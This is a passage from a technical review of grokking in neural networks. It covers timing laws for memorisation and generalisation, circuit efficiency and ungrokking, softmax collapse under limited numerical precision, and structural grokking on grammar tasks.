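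The other suspected artefact is epoch-wise double descent on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels. Here the new final layer classified correctly labelled images better than the network's own final layer, in both the training and test sets, so the network was not making full use of its features. Without the wrong labels, the double descent and the signs of damage both disappeared. This confirms that the wrong labels cause the effect in this setting. But explanations based on learning speed or on memorised exceptions predict the same result, so the control can't be used to distinguish between them.

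## What decides which solution is reached first

A network can still learn a slow rule first if memorising takes even longer. To find out when this happens, Song and Ye timed the two processes separately in networks of many sizes. They expected grokking only in networks that memorise their training set faster than they learn the rule.

### Timing each process

To time the rule, they trained small transformers on half of the division table and recorded the first epoch in which test accuracy reached 99%. This is the generalisation time, T_gen. To time memorisation, they trained the same networks on random labels and recorded the first epoch in which training accuracy reached 99%. This is the memorisation time, T_mem. Each random dataset had as many examples as the division training set it stood in for, and therefore took the same number of bits to store:

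K = ½ p(p − 1) × log₂(p + 2)

Here p is the modulus, and the extra 2 allows for the division and equals signs.

The main experiment covered the ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten runs for each network size. The networks had two layers and differed only in width, which gave them from about 17,000 to about 2 million parameters. Training lasted up to 5,000 epochs and used a weight decay of 1.0 and dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals.

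Song and Ye then looked for grokking on the division task itself. They counted a network size as grokking if, in all ten runs, test accuracy reached 98% at least one epoch after training accuracy reached 99%. An epoch here is only 10 to 19 training steps, so this definition includes delays far shorter than in the run that Power and colleagues featured.

The networks behaved in one of three ways, depending on their size. The smallest underfitted, meaning neither training nor test accuracy became high within the training limit. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule without delay, and the largest memorised first and generalised later.

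For p = 113, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store the training labels. The first networks to learn the rule were slightly smaller than that, so they could not have memorised all the labels. But networks with twice that capacity also generalised immediately. Grokking therefore requires a network that has enough capacity to memorise the labels and can also memorise them quickly.

Part of the immediate regime may come from how Song and Ye measured accuracy. They recorded training accuracy with dropout on and test accuracy with it off, which lowers training accuracy relative to test accuracy. On random labels, measuring with dropout off made memorisation appear 2 to 14 times faster, with the largest difference in narrow networks. Some networks that seemed to generalise immediately might show a short delay if both accuracies were measured the same way.

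### Two fitted laws

Song and Ye summarised their measurements in two formulas, where P is the number of parameters:

T_gen = A pᵃ P⁻ᵇ

T_mem = B exp(γf), with f = K / (0.785 P)

The quantity f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the labels would fill. The fitted values are A ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸, a ≈ −0.452, b ≈ 1.11, B ≈ 2.94 and γ ≈ 15.5.

For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 examples of about 6.85 bits each, or about 43,300 bits in total. The formulas then give the following times.

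| Parameters | Share of capacity filled (f) | Epochs to learn the rule | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 267 | about 15,200 |
| 200,000 | 0.28 | 124 | 212 |
| 400,000 | 0.14 | 57 | 25 |

A network with 200,000 parameters reaches the general rule before it memorises, while one with 400,000 memorises first. At about 243,000 parameters, both solutions take about 100 epochs to reach.

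The order changes because the two times depend differently on model size. Doubling the number of parameters always divides T_gen by about 2.2. It also halves f, which reduces the factor exp(γf) to its square root. That factor falls from 72 at 200,000 parameters to 8.5 at 400,000.

In two other runs by Song and Ye, networks with about 99,000 parameters had not finished memorising random labels after 30,000 epochs, so the figure of 15,200 is too low. One likely reason is that the averages behind the formula leave out every run that did not finish within the training limit. For T_mem, this excluded 966 of 1,640 runs.

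In the row for 200,000 parameters, the network reaches the rule well before it memorises. But in the actual division experiments, even networks with about 138,000 parameters memorised first in all ten runs. They learned the rule after a short delay, which was two epochs at its shortest.

The 400,000 row lies outside the range used for the fit, which for p = 113 ended at about 250,000 parameters. A second fit of T_mem that covers larger networks gives 56 epochs for this row, almost the same as the time for the rule. But memorisation does come first in larger networks. One run with about 554,000 parameters reached 99% training accuracy at epoch 55 and 99% test accuracy at epoch 95.

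The exponential in T_mem may come from interference between examples. Suppose that preserving one stored example rules out c of the P directions in which the parameters can move. A random update then keeps, on average, a share 1 − c/P of its squared length. After corrections for n examples it keeps

(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nc/P)

If learning slows in proportion, the time to memorise grows as exp(nc/P). Song and Ye set c to the number of possible wrong answers, which is 114 for p = 113. This makes the exponent 3.6 at 200,000 parameters, close to the 4.3 in the fitted formula. They chose this value of c after seeing the data and have not measured it in a network, so the calculation shows only that interference could be strong enough. They have no comparable explanation for the effect of network size on T_gen.

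### Predicting where grokking begins

Song and Ye used the crossing of the two measured curves to predict the smallest size at which all ten runs grok. The rank correlation between predicted and observed sizes was 0.988, where 1 would mean the same order. Grokking typically began at a size 32% below the crossing, which is the same gap as the 48% overestimate mentioned earlier. The crossing also predicted the onset better than an estimate based on capacity alone.

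This is weaker evidence than a true forecast, because T_gen and the delay come from the same record of test accuracy. The ten primes are also close together, so any quantity that grows with the size of the task would rank them in roughly the right order.

The constant overestimate has no established cause. Real division answers may be easier to fit than random labels, because a partly built rule gets some of the training examples right. Training accuracy would then reach 99% sooner, and grokking would begin in smaller networks than predicted from the random-label times.

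The size of the error changes with the task and the training settings. For modular addition and multiplication, grokking began about 60% below the crossing. Song and Ye could locate both the crossing and the onset in only some combinations of prime and setting: 19 of 42 when they varied the weight decay, 14 of 25 for the share of the table used in training, 6 of 25 for the learning rate (the size of each training step) and 2 of 25 for the number of layers. They conclude that numerical predictions must be recalibrated for each setting, and that their results on depth and initial weight size are inconclusive.

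### A predicted limit to grokking

The fitted formulas also imply that some tasks are too large for any network to grok consistently. In these formulas, T_mem never falls below B (about 3 epochs), however large the network is, while T_gen keeps falling. The two curves therefore cross a second time, at about 5 million parameters for p = 113. Grokking should occur only between the two crossings.

Writing x for γf and setting the two times equal gives

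x − b ln x = R(p)

where R(p) collects everything that depends on the prime and falls as the prime grows. The left side has its minimum, about 0.99, at x = b. For p = 113, R is about 2.13, so there are two solutions. They move closer together as p increases and meet at p ≈ 168, in a network with about 1.8 million parameters. For larger primes there is no solution, which means that the rule should always come first.

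Song and Ye tested this on primes they had not used for the fit. The range of network sizes that grokked did narrow, and at 193, 197 and 199 no size they tried had a delay in all ten runs. But they found five exceptions between 168 and 193: three sizes at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191. The uncertainty interval for the limit, 149 to 193, includes all five.

The strict definition of grokking also makes the limit look sharper than it is. At p = 197, one network of about 3.3 million parameters had a delay in eight of ten runs, though the delay never exceeded two epochs. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly, with five runs for each, the average curves still crossed at all six primes they tried between 173 and 197, where the fitted formulas allow no crossing.

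The second crossing has even less support. Networks 1,000 units wide do not stop grokking in the way the formulas suggest. At p = 149, their delay averaged 36 epochs over five runs, although one run had no delay.

Changing the amount of training data gave clearer support for the general idea. A smaller training set needs less memory, so using one should bring grokking back at p = 197. Grokking returned in networks with about 760,000 parameters when the share of the table used for training fell from 50% to 40%. With 30%, it began at about 210,000 parameters, and with 25% at about 110,000.

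### Grokking across network sizes

Davies and colleagues were the first to demonstrate model-wise grokking, which is grokking as a function of network size. In their division experiments, they trained networks of each width for 400,000 steps. Medium-sized networks fitted the training set but did badly on the test set, and only larger ones did well on both. As width increased, test loss fell, rose around the size at which networks could fit the training set, and then fell again.

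Song and Ye's main experiment had no such middle range, because networks just large enough to fit the training set also learned the rule. Weight decay could explain the difference, since Davies and colleagues used 0.00001, a hundred thousand times less than Song and Ye. In a separate test at p = 113, Song and Ye found that T_gen was proportional to weight decay to the power of −0.51. If that relation held down to 0.00001, far below the test's lowest value of 0.01, the rule would take several hundred times longer to learn at the weight decay Davies and colleagues used.

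With a rule this slow to learn and a fixed number of training steps, some networks would be large enough to finish memorising but too small to finish learning the rule. Model-wise grokking needs a range of sizes like this, so it can appear or disappear when the training settings change. This is another reason not to treat network size as a general substitute for training time.

Huang and colleagues varied network size and the number of training examples together, and drew two boundaries that divide the combinations into four regimes. The first is the largest training set a network can memorise, which grows with network size. The second is the critical dataset size, the number of examples at which memorising and the rule are equally efficient. It falls as networks get larger.

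| Regime | Training set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | Too large to memorise | The network memorises part of it, then may learn some or all of the rule |
| Ungrokking | Small enough to memorise, but below the critical size | The network only memorises |
| Semi-grokking | Small enough to memorise, and near the critical size | Test accuracy rises late and only partly |
| Grokking | Small enough to memorise, and above the critical size | The network memorises, then learns the rule |

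They tested this on modular addition with 15 widths, from 4 to 100, and 11 runs at each width. With 2,600 training examples, test accuracy first improved with width, fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and then improved again. With 3,000 examples, accuracy only dipped between widths 28 and 36. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy rose steadily with width, so the double descent over network size disappeared.

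The framework also predicted that a harder rule would bring the double descent back, because the network would need more examples before the rule became the more efficient solution. Huang and colleagues replaced the sum with its square, (a + b)² modulo 113, and kept 3,000 training examples. Test accuracy then fell to zero at width 24, which it had not done for simple addition.

Huang and colleagues' critical dataset size determines which solution a network ends up with, whereas Song and Ye's crossing concerns which one it reaches first. The two approaches overlap in the grokking regime but make different predictions for networks with enough capacity to memorise. Huang and colleagues expect such networks to memorise before they generalise, but many of Song and Ye's did not memorise first. The share of the table used for training may explain part of the difference, since it was 16–39% for Huang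 and colleagues and 50% in Song and Ye's main experiment. With a smaller share, networks memorise faster and learn the rule more slowly, so they are more likely to memorise first.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random labels. To learn the rule for addition, the networks had to be about 1,570 times as large as a network trained on addition alone. Their explanation is that the random labels force a network to keep memorising, and only a very large network has parameters to spare for the rule. But doubling the number of random labels barely changed the size required, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Huang and colleagues may have tried too few sizes to detect a difference.

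### Settings that change the order

The largest survey of training settings is by Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, who trained 384 networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. They were simple networks with two hidden layers and no attention, trained for up to 150,000 steps. In 297 of the runs, test accuracy passed 95%. The number of steps this took was roughly

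T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. By this formula, doubling the training data makes the network generalise about 4.1 times sooner. Doubling the weight decay makes it 1.6 times sooner, doubling the learning rate 1.4 times and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. Kataria ran each combination only once and used just three widths.

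Extra width seems to help a narrow network learn the rule but makes little difference to one that is already wide. This would explain why Kataria found only a small effect, while Song and Ye's formula for T_gen implies that doubling the width makes learning more than four times faster. Song and Ye fitted their formula mostly to narrow networks. In four single runs with widths from 64 to 512, they found that the time scaled as width to the power of −0.12, an even weaker effect than Kataria's.

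The evidence does not support Kataria's further claim of a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0, below which training dynamics suppress generalisation however long training continues. Up to 60% of the networks with a weight decay of 0.1 still generalised, and the others might have done so with more than 150,000 steps of training. In Song and Ye's test, all networks above a certain width learned the rule even with a weight decay of 0.01.

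Kataria's account of how the settings interact is also unreliable. In the fit, the effects of more data on the benefits of a higher learning rate and of more weight decay have the same sign. Yet Kataria interprets them as showing that more data strengthens the first benefit and weakens the second, which cannot both be right.

The table combines these results with Song and Ye's measurements of memorisation.

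| Change | Time to memorise | Time to learn the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Falls steeply when capacity is tight | Falls, but only slightly in wide networks |
| More training examples | Rises | Falls |
| More weight decay | Rises | Falls |
| Higher learning rate | Falls when capacity is plentiful, otherwise varies | Falls |

More data and more weight decay favour the rule on both counts, so they are the most dependable ways to make a network reach it earlier relative to the other solutions. The effect of learning rate is harder to predict. When random labels filled about 4% of a network's capacity, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the memorisation time from about 120 epochs to 17. When they filled 38%, raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.0003 cut the time from 1,507 epochs to 558, but raising it further to 0.001 increased the time to 814. Each time is an average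 of only two runs.

### How strongly weight decay shortens the delay

Researchers agree that weight decay brings the rule forward, but they disagree about how much. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, extend the weight-norm argument of Liu and colleagues. They derive that the delay between memorising and generalising is proportional to

(1/(ηλ)) × log(N_mem/N_post)

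where N_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has memorised the training set, and N_post is the squared norm after it has generalised. In their experiments this ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. Because of the logarithm, the largest ratio implies a delay only about 1.7 times as long as the smallest. Weight decay matters more, as in Liu and colleagues' formula. They report that 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a parity task fit the law well.

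Under this law, doubling the weight decay should halve the delay, but it shortens T_gen by only about 30% according to Song and Ye's estimate and 36% according to Kataria's. The reduction should be somewhat less than half, because T_gen is the whole time until the network generalises, including the time it spends memorising. Another likely cause is normalisation, which rescales signals inside a network to a standard size. In a simplified network that Song and Ye trained on modular subtraction, the delay was proportional to weight decay to the power of −1.04 without normalisation and −0.46 with full normalisation. Their transformers use normalisation, which fits their weaker result. Normalisation cannot explain all of the disagreement with the law, because Kataria's networks had no normalisation layers and still gave an exponent of −0.64.

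Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) later tested the norm's role directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They rescaled a simple network's weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The network grokked at every value in the main range they tested, but holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time it took. Across the experiments, varying the norm changed the grokking time about nineteenfold, while varying the learning rate changed it about twofold.

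This is good evidence that the norm affects how fast that kind of network learns. It is also hard to reconcile with the group's earlier derivation, in which the delay is the time the norm takes to shrink, because the network in the later experiment still learned the rule even though its norm could not shrink.

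## What decides which solution survives

A network that answers every training example correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. For each input, it gives every possible answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. If there are two possible answers and the right one scores 5 higher, the loss is about 0.0067. Doubling both scores widens the difference to 10 and cuts the loss to about 0.000045, without changing the network's answer.

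Larger scores usually require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Varma, Shah and colleagues, argues that this trade-off decides between solutions that fit the training set equally well. A circuit is more efficient if it produces a stronger output for the same parameter size. If the general rule is more efficient than memorisation, shifting strength from memorisation to the rule keeps the training scores the same and reduces the penalty. Training therefore favours the shift even when the network already gets every training example right.

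This gives a reason for the preference that Davies and colleagues assumed. It also helps explain why a network in Truong and colleagues' experiment learned the rule even though its weight norm could not shrink. At a fixed norm, a more efficient circuit produces larger scores and so a lower cross-entropy.

### How strength divides between two circuits

Whether the network drops the memorising solution completely depends on how fast outputs grow with parameters. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's parameters by c multiplies its output by c^κ. In a simple network without bias terms, κ is the number of layers. If P is the circuit's norm at output strength 1, its squared norm at strength w is

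w^(2/κ) × P²

In a hypothetical example, P is 1 for the rule and 2 for the memorising solution, and the two together must produce an output of 10.

| Strength of the rule | Strength of memory | Squared norm if κ = 1 | Squared norm if κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With κ = 1, the arrangement with the smallest weight-decay penalty keeps some of the memorising solution, because each circuit's penalty rises faster than its strength, but with κ = 2 it keeps none. Varma and colleagues prove this in general for circuits that give identical scores on the training set. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit survives. The proof treats the circuits as separate parts whose strengths training can adjust freely, which is a simplification for circuits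 that share weights.

### A simulation of grokking

According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are enough to produce grokking: one circuit works on new inputs and another does not, the one that works is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. They demonstrated this by replacing the network with two fixed lookup tables and letting gradient descent adjust only the strength of each. Both tables are right on the training set, but the memorising one gives confident wrong answers on test inputs.

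Each strength is a product of two factors, one of which starts at zero. The starting value of the other factor controls how fast the strength changes, as explained earlier for products of small weights. For the memorising table, that starting value is 1 and P is 2. The simulation uses κ = 1.2.

| Version | P for the rule | Rule's starting factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 0.005 | Memory grows first; the rule grows noticeably from about step 2,500 and takes over |
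| Rule less efficient | 4 | 0.005 | The rule never grows, and test loss stays high |
| Equal speeds | 1 | 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss |

Only the first version groks. In that version, by the formula above, the rule should end up eight times as strong as the memorising table, so the table still has some effect but no longer decides the answers. Varma and colleagues did not simulate removing the first ingredient, but the result follows from the set-up. If the slower, more efficient table were also wrong on new inputs, it would replace the memorising one without improving the test score.

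The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient, but not that they operate in real networks. To test whether they do, Varma and colleagues tracked one randomly chosen transformer as it learned addition modulo 113. Its training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when its weight norm was at its highest. The norm then fell, and by step 1,500 the rule contributed more to the correct scores than the memorising solution did. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. Their method of separating the two contributions tends to overestimate the rule's, so the exact step at which the rule overtook memorisation is uncertain.

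### The critical dataset size

With few training examples, as in Huang and colleagues' narrow networks, memorising can be more efficient than the general rule. Varma and colleagues explain why the rule should become the more efficient solution as the training set grows.

The argument compares a network trained on some dataset with a second one trained on the same data plus one example. The second network can't be more efficient on average, because it would then have been the better solution for the smaller dataset too. If the first network already predicts the new example, it doesn't have to change, so its efficiency stays the same. A memorising solution has to change for nearly every new example, so its efficiency falls.

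A second invented example turns this into a threshold. Suppose that, at output strength 1, the rule has a squared norm of 900 and the memorising solution has a squared norm of 0.5 for each example it stores. With 1,000 examples, memory costs 500 and is more efficient than the rule. With 3,000 it costs 1,500 and is less efficient. The two are equal when

0.5 × D = 900, so D = 1,800

This is the critical dataset size. The strength of weight decay multiplies both sides of the equation, so it cancels. Real memorising circuits need not add the same amount for each example, as the argument requires only that the total keeps rising as examples are added. If a task has few possible inputs, even the full set of them may be smaller than the critical size, and the rule would then never become the more efficient solution.

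### Measuring efficiency and cutting the training set

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers. To test the first, they compared networks that only memorised with networks that used only the rule. They produced the memorising networks by training on random labels. To get the rule networks, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the waves of the circle method accounted for over 95% of the size of the output. For the same output strength, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while the norm of the rule networks did not depend on the size of the training set.

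The results varied a lot with the random initial weights, and some networks that memorised were more efficient than some that learned the rule. Varma and colleagues suspect that rules built from different frequencies differ in efficiency. Experiments with random labels may also underestimate how efficiently a network can memorise real sums, since it can store a single answer for both a + b and b + a.

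The second and most surprising prediction is that if a network has learned the rule and its training set then shrinks below the critical size, weight decay should favour memorising again. Varma and colleagues, who named this ungrokking, trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued on a small subset, of between 390 and 1,494 pairs in one set of runs. Although the networks already answered every pair in the subset correctly, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero when the subset was small enough, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

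Networks often forget old material when they train on something new, but here the experimenters only removed training examples. An account in which training slowly finds the general rule doesn't explain why the network would later lose it. The efficiency account predicted both this reversal and a sharp threshold, so the result is the best evidence for that account.

The third prediction is that the threshold does not depend on the strength of weight decay. For addition, the curves of final test accuracy against dataset size were nearly the same at every strength tested. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and weight decay did not move the threshold in most of them. Kataria's proposed boundary doesn't contradict this, because it concerns which networks generalise in the time allowed, not which solution they eventually end up with.

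### Networks that stop halfway

Near the critical size, a network could end up with either circuit or keep both, and the theory does not predict which. If the network keeps both, Varma and colleagues expect semi-grokking, in which the late rise in test accuracy stops partway.

To look for it, they trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended with clearly partial generalisation, and the run they used as an illustration reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs, then its weight norm dropped suddenly and its test accuracy rose to 100%.

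Varma and colleagues suspect that this network had found a more efficient version of the rule. They also guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training. The six runs are therefore weaker evidence than ungrokking, because they show that a mixture can last for a very long time but not that it is a stable end point.

The threshold also differs between experiments. A network that started from random weights ended at about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule reached the same level with only 800 to 1,000. Training on the full table may produce a more efficient rule, which would explain the difference. In the invented example, halving the rule's squared norm from 900 to 450 also halves the critical size, from 1,800 examples to 900. If so, the threshold depends on which circuits a network has learned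 as well as on the task. Varma and colleagues themselves describe the critical dataset size as oversimplified.

It is less clear what sets the threshold in other tasks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that, in a transformer with about 12,000 parameters, the share of the data needed for grokking varies more with the number of possible answers than with the structure of the task. In the study's initial single runs, training on a graphics processor seemed to suppress grokking, but this effect and two others disappeared in repeated runs with different random seeds. Single runs near a threshold are therefore weak evidence.

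The critical size also doesn't indicate how quickly a network will learn. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites parity experiments in which networks generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn from a larger one in the time allowed. A given training run may therefore end before the network learns the more efficient solution.

### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes replace a memorising solution even without weight decay, which would be unexpected if efficiency mattered only because of weight decay. Power and colleagues featured a run that used none, and Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that some other effect, perhaps a bias in gradient descent itself, also favours efficient solutions, and that the speed of the transition depends on the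 sum of the two effects. That would explain why grokking becomes slower with less weight decay but doesn't always vanish. They leave open how strong the other effect is.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studied such a bias mathematically. The bias is towards a large margin, where the margin is the smallest lead the right answer has on any training example. Finding the largest margin for a given weight norm is the same problem as finding the smallest norm for a given margin, so this bias favours efficiency across the whole network.

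They first analysed networks with large initial weights and a small amount of weight decay. If α is the initial scale and λ the strength of the decay, the solution changes abruptly near time

(1/λ) × log α

Until shortly before then, the weights shrink but keep almost the same direction, and the network behaves like the lazy solution described earlier. Shortly afterwards, it reaches a solution that meets the basic conditions for the largest margin, although the proof does not guarantee that the margin is the largest possible.

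The formula resembles the one Liu and colleagues derived from a special weight norm, but the explanation is different. In the networks Lyu and colleagues analyse, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves every answer unchanged. These networks can therefore give the same answers at any norm, so generalisation doesn't require a special one.

One of their examples shows how much the change can matter. The input has 100,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, and only three of them determine the label. Up to constant factors, the early solution needs about 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 examples to generalise. The late solution tends to use few inputs and needs about 3² × ln(100,000), or roughly 100. With 256 examples, the network fitted its training set quickly, failed on new inputs for a long time, and then reached 100% test accuracy. A large margin helps only if it suits the data, and Lyu and colleagues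 also constructed a case in which the same change makes a network that had generalised fail on new inputs.

Gradient descent keeps increasing the margin even without weight decay, as earlier proofs had shown for networks of this kind. Lyu and colleagues tested how long this takes for a two-layer network on addition modulo 97. They increased the step size as the loss fell, which let them simulate very long training times. Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% between time 10^100 and time 10^10,000. With weight decay, the jump came after about ten million steps of size 0.002, or a time of roughly 20,000.

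The bias that Varma and colleagues had in mind exists, but in its pure form it is far too slow to explain grokking in practice. The adaptive optimisers used in most grokking experiments keep taking sizeable steps when the gradients become tiny, which could make the same process much faster. Noise is another possible source of such a bias. Lyu and colleagues cite a proof that, in a simple linear network, adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step slowly moves the network from a solution that fails on new inputs to one that works.

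### When rounding errors stop learning

Some networks may fail to grok without weight decay because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The softmax sums e^score over all possible answers, and once the right answer's lead over the others combined exceeds about 16.6, the other terms are lost to rounding. The calculated loss is then exactly zero, and the right answer's score receives no gradient. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse.

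Networks reach this point because enlarging all the scores reduces the loss once every training answer is right. Prieto and colleagues found that updates after memorisation point largely in the direction that enlarges the scores. In the output layers, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.9, where 1 means they are identical. Without weight decay, the scores keep growing until the rounding errors begin.

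A network with two hidden layers was trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When trained on 40% of the pairs, it memorised them and never improved on the test set. With more data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when rounding errors set in. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed this stop. Manually setting the gradients for the right answers to zero halted generalisation in a similar way.

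Prieto and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first replaces the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, and with it the network grokked on 40% of the pairs without weight decay. The second removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so that training can't simply enlarge them. This also eliminated the delay, and on subtraction modulo 113 a transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

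Squared error does not reward larger scores in this way, since a score above the target increases the loss. Prieto and colleagues argue that this is why Kumar and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay. They add that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in those settings, so the choice of loss can't be the whole explanation.

The first remedy changes both the loss and the rounding, which leaves some doubt about which change matters. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed most of that doubt by keeping the loss the same but rewriting its calculation so that the small terms are not rounded away. They trained two-layer networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With either version, test accuracy reached 61% by about step 1,250, when the lead crossed the 32-bit threshold. It then fell to 23% with the standard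 calculation but kept rising to 85% with the corrected one.

The drop comes from Adam, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. That average shrinks while the rounded gradients are near zero. When a few examples fall back below the threshold, their gradients return at full size, and dividing by the tiny average produces a huge step. Other researchers had proposed that these jumps, known as slingshots, cause grokking. In Barron and colleagues' experiments, the corrected calculation removed the slingshots, and the networks generalised better without them.

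Rounding can lower test accuracy even with weight decay. On addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, networks averaged 94% test accuracy with the standard calculation, 97% with the exponential-free function of Prieto and colleagues, and 100% with the corrected calculation.

### What weight decay does

Weight decay keeps the scores from growing without limit. Prieto and colleagues argue that its main role in grokking is to do this and to avoid rounding errors. In their view, generalisation comes late because enlarging the weights at first reduces the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the weight-decay penalty. Training starts to follow the other directions, which change the answers, only when these two effects balance.

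This explains why many networks stall without weight decay, but not ungrokking. Enlarging all the scores leaves the answers unchanged, so it would not turn a network that has learned the rule into one that memorises. The efficiency account does explain that reversal. A useful test would be to take a network that has learned the rule, shrink its training set, and continue training without weight decay and with the rounding corrected. If weight decay is the only reason training favours efficient circuits, the network should keep the rule.

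The weight norm alone isn't enough to determine which account is right. Kataria tracked it in 14 runs with a clear delay, and in every one it was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised, at a median of 0.42 times the earlier value. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments without weight decay, it rose substantially while the networks generalised. Efficiency is a ratio, so it can improve in both cases, provided that in the second the outputs grow faster than the rising norm would normally make them. Prieto and colleagues did not measure the efficiency of the separate circuits.

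Barron and colleagues also worked out where the two pressures balance for networks trained with Adam and weight decay. Adam adds a small constant ε to the running average before dividing by it, and the right answer's lead stops growing at about ln(1/ε). With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit rounding threshold. Near that point, weight decay of strength λ acts like a penalty of strength ελ on the squared norm. This supports Varma and colleagues' assumption of a squared-norm penalty, at least for networks that have nearly settled.

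### Subnetworks and memorised exceptions

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) describes the competition in terms of how many units take part, using networks that learn a parity task. According to Varma and colleagues, a sparse subnetwork produced the scores that generalised, and it grew as the network grokked. Lyu and colleagues add that the number of active units fell considerably as test accuracy began to improve.

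A solution with fewer active units can still be less efficient, because its weights can have a larger norm. A single weight of 10 has a squared norm of 100, while fifty weights of 1 have a squared norm of 50. The parity result fits the efficiency account if the sparse subnetwork also needs a smaller norm for the same output.

Even a network that has learned the rule must memorise random wrong labels to fit them. Doshi and co-authors (2023) found networks that keep memorised wrong labels alongside the rule. The efficiency account allows for this, because memorising a wrong label still reduces the training loss.

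In this case the strength of weight decay should matter, because storing an exception lowers the cross-entropy but raises the penalty in proportion to the weight decay. Storing it lowers the total loss only if weight decay is weak enough. Otherwise, the network should follow the rule and leave the wrong label unfitted. The critical dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because it concerns a choice between two solutions that both fit every example.

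Varma and colleagues expect larger networks trained on varied data to have many circuits, for instance for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that differ widely in speed and efficiency. Arithmetic tasks produce a sudden jump because they have only two groups of circuits, one fast and inefficient, the other slow and efficient. In a language model, no single circuit fits all the training data, so comparing circuits by the norm they need for the same training loss is not straightforward.

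## How training data decide between heuristic, memory and rule

In modular division, the zero heuristic covers about 1% of the training pairs, so a network must fit the rest another way. By contrast, researchers who study grammar learning use artificial training sets in which a heuristic gives the correct answer to every question, as the true rule does. A network can then keep the heuristic permanently without making any training errors. Whether it does depends largely on which other sentences are in the training data.

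### Two rules for the same sentences

In question formation, the network turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", to the front. The linear heuristic moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the heuristic gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

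In tense inflection, the network changes a sentence from the past to the present. The linear heuristic makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, while the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the rule gives "smiles" and the heuristic gives "smile".

Every training example in these tasks is ambiguous, meaning that the heuristic and the rule give the same answer. The ordinary test set contains new sentences of the same kind, while the out-of-distribution test set contains only sentences on which the heuristic and the rule disagree. Question formation is usually scored by the share of the network's questions that begin with the right auxiliary. On the out-of-distribution test, a network that follows the rule scores 100%, one that follows the heuristic scores 0%, and one that guesses among the four possible auxiliaries scores about 25%.

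### A late switch from one rule to the other

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers have a strong bias towards the heuristic on tests like these. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues argued that earlier experimenters had stopped training too soon. They trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each depth. At the best depth, average out-of-distribution accuracy on question formation was below 40% when earlier studies would have stopped, but approached 90% by the end. They called this late improvement structural grokking.

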